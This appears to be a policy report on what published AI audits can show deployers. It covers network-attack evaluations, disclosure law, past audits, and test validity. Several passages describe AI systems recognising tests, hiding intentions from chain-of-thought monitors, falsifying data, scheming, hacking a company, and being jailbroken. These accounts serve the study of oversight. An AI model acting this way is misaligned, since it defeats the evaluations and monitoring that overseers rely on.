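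| A router fault let models disguise their traffic as internal | Overstates what an outsider could do; more relevant to an intruder who already has a foothold |
| A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and the security patches predated September | Overstates the danger to a bank with up-to-date protection |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Could go either way: fewer weaknesses to exploit, but less to search through |
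| No human helped, and better tools or a bigger budget might have improved the results | Understates what a skilled attacker with such a model could do |

A bank's security team might read this report to defend the bank or to decide whether to buy access to Astra.

The report matters for the bank's defence whether or not the bank is an OpenAI customer, because attackers choose their own tools. The team may conclude that an AI model can turn a foothold in a well-built network into control of its most sensitive part, without human help and for less than a human specialist would charge for a day. It should therefore no longer assume that this kind of attack requires rare skill. If nobody looks at overnight alerts until morning, an attack as fast as the report's quickest run could be over by then.

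The team cannot conclude that an attack on the bank would probably succeed, because AISI didn't test whether the models could avoid being noticed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier assessment by Irregular, another outside evaluator, provides some evidence on this. It used short, separate challenges, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Good monitoring may therefore still catch such an attacker, though short challenges are weak evidence about an operation that lasts many hours.

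Irregular's report also shows the risk of relying on one audit. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI then tested the same model, which defeated a hardened network in every completed run. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened", and the router fault helped the model in AISI's test. Even so, a bank that had read only Irregular's conclusion might have felt safer than it should have.

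The team also should not spend its whole budget preparing for novel attacks. A week before AISI published, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. In response to Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security patches within hours, according to the summary in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

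The report is less helpful if the bank is considering buying Astra. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, on a version that predated the public launch. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) says OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards. OpenAI says that in its own tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, the earlier GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate doesn't translate into a percentage of attacks blocked, because a long attack involves many requests and OpenAI may notice the pattern.

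The bank also can't conclude that a competitor's model would be less dangerous, since AISI hasn't yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy. The audit doesn't show whether Astra explains mortgages correctly either, but it can help the bank decide what access to give a coding agent. An agent inside the bank would start roughly where the models in AISI's test did, on a machine connected to the network, so the bank would be wise to isolate that machine and give the agent as few passwords as possible, even with the safeguards on.

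A bank that wants evidence about its own network would do better to run its own test. AISI staff, for example, spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for faulty settings in a copy of AISI's research platform. They found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

### What audits of cloud services offer customers

Businesses that rent computing services had a similar problem, because each customer could hardly send its own inspectors to the supplier. Accountants developed a set of reports called System and Organization Controls (SOC). The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, says in *System and Organization Controls* that the reports are meant to help users assess and address the risks of outsourcing.

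SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports can come from the same audit but have different readers. According to Withum's *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance*, a SOC 2 report is only for the supplier's management, its customers and other specified parties. Anyone may read a SOC 3 report, and suppliers generally use it for marketing. According to TrustAtlas, a guide to such reports, the SOC 3 report contains the auditor's opinion, management's statement that its controls worked, and a brief description of the system. It omits the details of the controls, the auditor's tests and any failures the auditor found. TrustAtlas advises serious buyers to ask for the SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement.

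A SOC 2 report also lists the controls that customers have to supply themselves. A cloud company can require strong passwords, for example, but only the customer knows when an employee has left and should lose access. If the customer forgets to remove that access, the auditor's favourable opinion of the supplier won't help. The Journal of Accountancy says that such reports give customers useful information about a risk but do not relieve them of responsibility for it.

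An AI equivalent of SOC 2 would start with an exact description of the service: the model version, the filters, how long the company keeps customers' data, and which other companies handle it. It would list the auditor's tests and all the failures, including ordinary ones that catastrophic-risk reports leave out, such as inventing facts, leaking data and following hidden instructions. It would cover several months, so that customers could see whether safeguards kept working through updates, and it would specify which changes make the results out of date.

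The most useful part of a published audit might be its list of the controls customers need to have in place. For a bank, these could include having a person approve payments, limiting what an agent can open, keeping logs, and retesting after changing the agent's instructions. A finding such as "safe for customer service" would then apply only to customers who do these things. The result in AISI's Zero Energy report depended partly on whether anybody was watching the network, which shows why such a list is necessary.

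Current proposals for sharing evaluation results give customers little attention. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and official evaluators, and the developers or owners of a system, who may need full details of its weaknesses. A bank that only buys access to a model has no obvious place among these except as a member of the public. Many of the details the bank needs would not help an attacker much, so a confidential report for customers seems feasible.

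If developers gave the details only to customers, independent specialists could no longer look for mistakes in the auditor's work, and the public would see little more than advertising. A confidential customer report should therefore supplement a detailed public one. The comparison with cloud services is also imperfect, because a SOC auditor mostly checks whether a company follows its own procedures. Such checks can have a yes-or-no result, such as whether an employee lost access on the right day. But a model can answer the same question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, so an AI report would need error rates as well as a list of working controls.

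### What the law makes developers disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to businesses that build those models into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The Act's minimum list includes the model's intended tasks, the rules for acceptable use, the technical requirements and some information about the training data. It does not include test results, which developers must record in a separate file that regulators can ask to see.

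Under the EU AI Act, a bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is entitled to documentation about the model, but a bank that buys a finished chatbot depends on what the seller passes on. The Act requires more for uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. The supplier of a high-risk system must tell deployers how accurate it is, which circumstances could create risks, and how people should oversee it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

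The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. The International Network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results apply outside the test. These requirements may improve the tests, but they don't entitle a customer to see them.

The United States has no general federal law that makes AI developers give customers their test results, though federal law does forbid deceptive claims about products. Since January 2026, California has required developers that release a new frontier model to publish its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law counts an incident as catastrophic only if it contributes to more than 50 deaths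 or serious injuries, or does more than $1 billion of damage, so a bank will find little in these summaries about everyday errors. A law that Colorado's legislature passed in 2024 was much closer to what deployers need. It required developers of high-risk systems to tell deployers about known limitations and how they had evaluated the system, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect.

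Deployers may get more from their contracts. Since January 2025, another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required banks to include rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts for technology that supports critical functions. Other deployers have to negotiate these rights, and a small business buying a standard subscription is unlikely to get them. A large customer could reasonably ask for a fixed model version, notice before any change to the model or its filters, and copies of any outside evaluators' reports on the version it is buying.

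## What has happened when audits were published

Publication is supposed to make developers more careful and help customers choose. Researchers can fairly easily check whether a company changed something after an audit was published, but showing that publication caused the change is much harder and usually requires a comparison with companies that nobody audited. Few researchers have attempted such a comparison for AI, and the best-known attempt concerns a product much simpler than a frontier model.

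### Face-analysis software

In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. *Gender Shades* tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru used the products as any customer could, so they didn't need the companies' cooperation. They used photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

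*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, 15 months after the original, and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. In this table, the gap is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | Named in the 2018 audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
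|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies named in the audit had released new versions of their systems. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

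There are good reasons to think the audit caused much of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and the companies improved most for the group the audit had shown they served worst. The timing fits too. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the paper in December 2017, about seven weeks before *The New York Times* reported the results. IBM released a new version 66 days after that private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. IBM already had new results when the audit came out, so it must have started work before the publicity, but it knew the publicity was coming.

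The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had improved by August 2018. Their overall error rates in 2018 were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier, which is consistent with no improvement, but they could also have started out much worse. The two companies also weren't chosen at random. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon after learning that police used its software, and Kairos because it had discussed *Gender Shades* in public. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and still had a large gap six months later. Perhaps reading about a competitor's faults puts less pressure on a company than reading about its own, though Kairos was also much smaller than IBM or Microsoft and may have had less money for a fix.

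The named companies improved at the task the auditors measured, but that did not make face recognition fair. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later examined 189 algorithms, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. In those checks, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Even on the original task, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

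As a side effect of the pressure, IBM assembled a large collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr to make its software more accurate. The people in the pictures had not agreed to this use.

### New York City's hiring audits

Buolamwini and Gebru chose which systems to audit, while New York City tried to make published audits routine by law. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that select job candidates with certain automated tools to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Most of these employers lease their tools from software companies, so they are deployers rather than developers.

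The auditor calculates how often the tool favours candidates of each sex and race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio, so it lets an employer keep using a tool that scores 0.5 if the employer publishes the figure.

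For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers for the audits, as a job applicant might. The students searched in autumn 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers had posted both. The students often ran out of time after clicking through many pages of privacy policies and diversity statements. None of the reports they found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

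Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can conclude from this that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one of them would have to publish an audit. Outsiders cannot see how a personnel department weighs a score, so each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

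An employer that posts no audit might not use an automated tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might never have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. It might also be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether the employer is complying.

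The search could establish little about compliance. The share of employers with a duty to publish an audit that had done so could be anywhere from under 5%, if all 373 employers that published no audit used a tool that the law covers, to 100%, if none of them did. Wright and colleagues also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law didn't apply to them, which may well be true but is their own judgment.

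When every company has to report, a missing report suggests bad results, because a company with good results has no reason to withhold them. Under Local Law 144, employers with nothing to report also publish nothing, so the public cannot tell them apart from employers hiding bad results. The city could solve most of this problem by simply requiring every large employer to file a signed statement, even if it used no covered tool. Some employers would lie, but inspectors could then catch them in a false statement, whereas now they have no statement to check.

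Some employers seem to be hiding bad results. In the published audits, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Another employer took its audit down before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. An employer with a bad result has a financial reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more.

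A longer search produced more audits but left the same uncertainty. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law. The city keeps no public register of audits, and some employers overwrite old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Researchers most need to know whether a tool became fairer after its first audit, but these gaps in the record make that hard to check.

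In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, reported on how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. City officials had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The comptroller's staff also tested the city's telephone hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

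Those 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. The officials therefore reviewed only employers that had at least tried to comply, and could learn nothing about those that had posted no audit. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This isn't reassuring, since most test complaints got lost and the department wasn't checking employers that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to start looking for violations that no one had complained about.

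The department may be changing its approach. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, who has more staff and a new research division and considers algorithmic decisions an agency priority. With enough investigators, the city could ask employers that have not published audits for the information that job applicants cannot get.

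### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports make it easier to trace an audit's effects, because METR published its objections and described what happened to many of them. There is no comparison group, but a researcher can check whether Anthropic changed something soon after METR raised it, and whether either organization gave a reason for the change.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a list of assumptions that METR asked the company to confirm. Some concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out of its reasoning without giving them up, and anyone who monitors that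 reasoning will be falsely reassured.

Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. METR asked for details. Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later described publicly how it had dealt with the problem in three of its models. Over the course of the drafts, METR's list shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor objections to 3 significant and 9 minor ones, although some of those at the end were new. (METR calls an objection significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.)

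Anthropic probably would not have made this correction without METR. It had given a wrong or at least overconfident answer, and it looked again because an outsider asked. But this happened before publication, and a confidential reviewer who asked the same question might have obtained the same correction. Anthropic may have taken more care because it knew METR would publish, but the review can't show how much difference that made.

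The next round went faster. METR sent Anthropic a draft review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic made the revisions in response to the draft and their correspondence. METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One was that Anthropic had mainly considered whether reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, might produce dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training might too.

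These changes mostly improved the written argument. METR's main disagreement remained after the revision. It suspected that the model could recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial, so its good behaviour in them might not mean much. METR had raised the same concern about the older models in October and had recommended testing how well models can tell a test from real use. It had also urged Anthropic in October to make more predictions about what its models could do, and in March it still complained that the company had made few falsifiable ones. The published advice had not yet produced evidence that satisfied METR, though five months is a short time to design new experiments and Opus 4.6 was a different model.

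Anthropic also left some problems that it could have fixed by editing. Its 2025 report had stated the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale. If that were false, Claude might have more chances to sabotage a company with weaker safeguards. The 2026 report omitted this assumption. METR wanted it restored, but the revised version still lacked it. Anthropic also kept the claim that none of 16 surveyed employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five of them had originally thought this likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

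METR's May 2026 review found that the case on automated research in Anthropic's February report was inadequately supported. METR criticised the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had considered the danger of AI fully automating research but not the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before then. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

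METR expected Anthropic to correct the February report and wrote a separate review of the corrected version it anticipated. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still contains the objections about the survey and about acceleration short of full automation, so the expected corrections did not resolve METR's main criticisms, though they may have resolved smaller ones.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did address acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI was significantly speeding up its research, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

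METR's criticism may have contributed to these changes, but the timing doesn't prove that it did. By August, Anthropic had newer models, and Claude was writing a large majority of the code in the company's products. Anthropic would have had trouble ignoring the effect on its research even if METR had never mentioned it. The evidence that METR influenced Anthropic is much stronger for the October and March drafts, where Anthropic answered specific questions within weeks or days.

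### The dispute over restaurant grades

Published inspections have a longer history outside AI, and restaurant hygiene was for many years the standard example of their success. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced window cards showing the letter grade from a restaurant's latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. They found that inspection scores rose, that a restaurant's hygiene began to affect how much customers spent there, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

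Hospital admissions for food poisoning were the most important part of the evidence. Inspectors may mark more generously when they know that a bad grade will drive customers away, so scores can rise while kitchens stay just as dirty. Admissions avoid this bias because hospitals have no such reason to turn patients away.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the result with more hospital records and with data on illnesses that doctors must report to the authorities. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its grades. Hospital admissions there were unusually high during the outbreak and would have fallen after it ended, with or without the grades. To check this, the researchers applied the same analysis to other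 Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

The re-analysis doesn't prove that the grades were useless, but it removes the main reason to believe that they prevented illness. It is also a reason for caution about the study of face-analysis software. Jin and Leslie had several years of data from before the change, both for Los Angeles and for the places they compared it with, and better data still undermined their conclusion. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier data on Amazon and Kairos. The stronger evidence for their conclusion is the named companies' own references to the audit and where the improvements occurred.

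### Which conditions went with an effect

Published audits have had the clearest effects when the audited company couldn't decide whether the audit applied to it. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which products to test, and IBM could not exempt itself. Anthropic agreed to METR's reviews, but METR then decided which claims to challenge. New York's employers, by contrast, decide for themselves whether they have to publish anything.

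Where audits had an effect, the auditors also identified a fault specific enough to fix and told the company before publication. IBM and Anthropic used that time to make changes. It probably helped that the changes were feasible. Microsoft could improve its software with more varied training photographs, and Anthropic could rewrite a weak argument in a week. But neither METR nor Anthropic had a quick way to find out what a model would do if it never treated a situation as a possible test.

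Repeating the same measurement also matters because it lets outsiders check whether a company has improved. Raji and Buolamwini could do this because they had kept the original photographs and method. In New York, an employer can replace last year's audit with this year's, so outsiders may be unable to compare the two.

There are too few cases to show which of these conditions matter most. An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, used random assignment, but it changed the auditors' incentives rather than whether their reports were published.

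There is even less evidence about deployers. Raji and Buolamwini measured the products' accuracy, not whether customers switched to a more accurate one. Campaigners cited *Gender Shades* when they urged Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police, and in June 2020 IBM left the market while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. But these were suppliers' decisions, and they came during nationwide protests against police racism, which are a more likely trigger than a two-year-old audit. METR's reviews record how Anthropic changed its documents, but not whether any bank or hospital used Claude differently as a result.

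The employers in New York are deployers. One told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city, to comply with the law. It was responding to the legal duty, not to an audit finding. A single reply can't show how common such decisions are.

The best evidence that published results affect customers' choices is still Jin and Leslie's finding about restaurant spending, which the re-analysis of illness did not address. But those customers had a much easier task than a deployer does. They saw a single letter on the door just as they were deciding where to eat. To use METR's March review, a bank would have had to know it existed, read 23 pages about sabotage, and work out whether any of the objections mattered for answering customers' questions about mortgages.

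## What tests can and cannot establish

METR's main objection to Anthropic's sabotage report, that the model might have recognised the tests, concerned validity.

A test is valid if it measures what people take its result to show. This is hard to achieve for concepts as abstract as "safety" or "robustness". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts and found recurring problems in the choice of tasks and scoring that undermined the conclusions people drew from the benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which summarises the review, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever material was convenient to collect, and only 16% used statistics to compare results.

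A test can give the same result every time and still be wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a set of multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. SecEval's settings limit each answer to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service that ran the model rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests produced error messages. The scoring program treated these messages as answers, found an occasional A, B, C or D in them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, accuracy was 81.4%.

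An auditor could have published the 0.3% figure in good faith, with every setting and run, and another laboratory could have repeated the test and got the same figure. Readers would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing about cybersecurity. A score that low looks suspicious because guessing would do better, but if a similar fault had cut the score to 50%, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

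Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* advises policymakers to compare what a developer claims with what it tested, and then to look for evidence that connects the two.

### Weak elicitation

A model's test results depend partly on the auditor's effort. The auditor decides how long the model may work, which tools it gets, and what software keeps track of its progress. If any of these is inadequate, the model will seem less able than it is.

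OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that performance on AISI's simulated computer networks improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the highest budget. An auditor who tested only with the smaller budget would have published a score that was accurate for that budget but understated the danger. OpenAI recommends that in such cases the report call the result a lower-bound estimate.

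Weak elicitation can also make comparisons between reports misleading. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions. A new model could therefore look less dangerous than the one it replaced only because its auditor had less time to elicit its capabilities.

A larger token budget doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests in which one model kept running out of tokens on a set of hacking tasks, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. If a report gives results at several budgets, readers can see whether the score levelled off. But a plateau shows only that more tokens wouldn't have helped with the same tools, and better software still might have. GPT-5.5, for example, performed better on long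 tasks when the software preserved the relevant parts of its earlier work.

The same problem affects tests of safeguards, where the auditor plays the attacker. AISI's experts found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden material across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. If an auditor had tried only simple prompts and failed, the report would have supported a claim only about unskilled attackers. A bank worried about organised crime would need to know who attacked the safeguards and for how long.

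### Models that recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. In each family of closed-source models, the newest scored highest.

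These scores show that models can recognise tests, but not that they behave differently when they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models that mentioned being in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model showed clear signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of the samples, but it still answered correctly.

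An auditor usually can't tell whether a model's recognition that it was being tested affected a particular result. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises the company's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also mentioned in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days for the tests. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A well-behaved model would produce such rates, but a badly behaved one might too if it knew it was being tested, so the likelihood ratio may be close to 1. Seven months earlier, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, this was because the model appeared to recognise the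 evaluation.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a count of how often models mention being tested is only a minimum for how often they recognise a test. Researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but that this is no longer visible in newer ones.

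Auditors who can adjust a model's internal activity have another way to check whether it behaves the same in tests as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then got it to behave during a test as it did with real users by adjusting its internal activity. Auditors who can only send the model messages can't do this, so a report's note on access matters a great deal for any finding of good behaviour.

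### Leaked test questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four public base models, which are models that have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. After answering one question from a test, some of them went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although nobody had shown them those questions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of one set of science questions and 96% of a set of programming problems. It had the highest average of the four models across 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. (The second figure probably understates its ability, since it might have solved some of the leaked problems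 anyway.)

These were tests of general ability. In a safety audit, the effect of a leak depends on what the test measures. If it measures whether a model can do something dangerous, a leak makes the model seem more dangerous than it is. A leak is more worrying for a deployer if the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, because the model can then seem safer than it is. It may have learned to refuse the published requests without learning to refuse similar ones.

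Some of the apparent evidence of leaks may only show that models are sensitive to wording. Researchers often suspect a leak when a model does worse on reworded questions, but *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases in which a model failed the original question and answered a reworded version correctly, which memorisation can't explain.

OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks. These prevent most leaks, but readers can't judge the questions for themselves. An auditor could reduce this problem by publishing a few examples and releasing old questions once it has replaced them.

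### Tests that are too easy or too narrow

In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon nearly reached the maximum score on Apollo Research's tests of the ability to sabotage AI research, and scored higher than the humans Apollo compared it with. Apollo said this made it less confident that it knew the limits of the model's abilities. A model that can just pass such a test gets almost the same score as one that could pass a far harder test.

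One of the simplest arguments for safety is that a model is too weak to do much harm, which makes its intentions matter less. Apollo could still make this argument in December 2025, when it wrote that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe through scheming. Once tests can no longer show that a model is weak, the case for safety has to depend on how the model tends to behave and how well people monitor it. A model's ability to recognize tests does the most damage to evidence about how it tends to behave.

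A test can also be too narrow. In July 2025, Apollo reported that its tests for precursors of scheming, the simpler skills that scheming seems to require, were of limited use in predicting results on its tests of scheming itself. An audit that measured only those skills would have been a poor guide to the risk of scheming.

Even a broad set of tests may come too late to catch a problem. In the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI agent hacked a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A report on the released version could have been accurate and still left out the most serious thing that went wrong.

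### Finding a danger and failing to find one

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model breaks into a well-defended network during a test, auditors know it has that ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the auditor may not have brought it out.

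When an audit doesn't find a dangerous ability, how much that proves depends on how good the search was. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and an auditor looks for it and finds nothing. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting the ability in a model that has it, the reader's estimate should fall to about 2%. If that chance was 50%, the estimate should fall only to 11%, and if it was 10%, only to 18%. If the auditor does find the ability, the quality of the search matters much less.

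Irregular's and AISI's reports disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra could defeat hardened networks. AISI's finding should count for more because AISI saw the model do it, unless the router fault made its network much weaker than it seemed.

Success on a test is strong evidence of an ability only if the success was genuine. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after its staff reviewed the successes and excluded those that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. Leaked answers can also produce false successes.

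Misbehaviour in a test is harder to interpret than ability. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it recognises that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. If a model sabotages a simulated company, the test establishes that it can do so, but not how often it would sabotage a real one.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations shouldn't be the main way of ensuring that AI is safe. This seems right for catastrophic risks, since a 2% chance may be far too high. For ordinary risks, a deployer rarely needs proof that an ability is absent, and a thorough search that finds nothing may be enough. But hardly anyone knows how often a given auditor's search would succeed. Auditors could estimate this by testing themselves on models that someone had deliberately made dangerous in ways the auditors didn't know about, and could publish how many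 they caught.

### Precise and vague claims

Tests are easier to interpret when the auditor knows in advance what the results will be used to decide. In September 2026, Apollo Research proposed organising embedded evaluations around developers' safety claims. The developer makes a claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it and publishes the result. Apollo says many of its principles come from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

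According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to make four claims confidently to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors. The claims are that training didn't reward subversion, that strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest the model has no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect reasoning about it.

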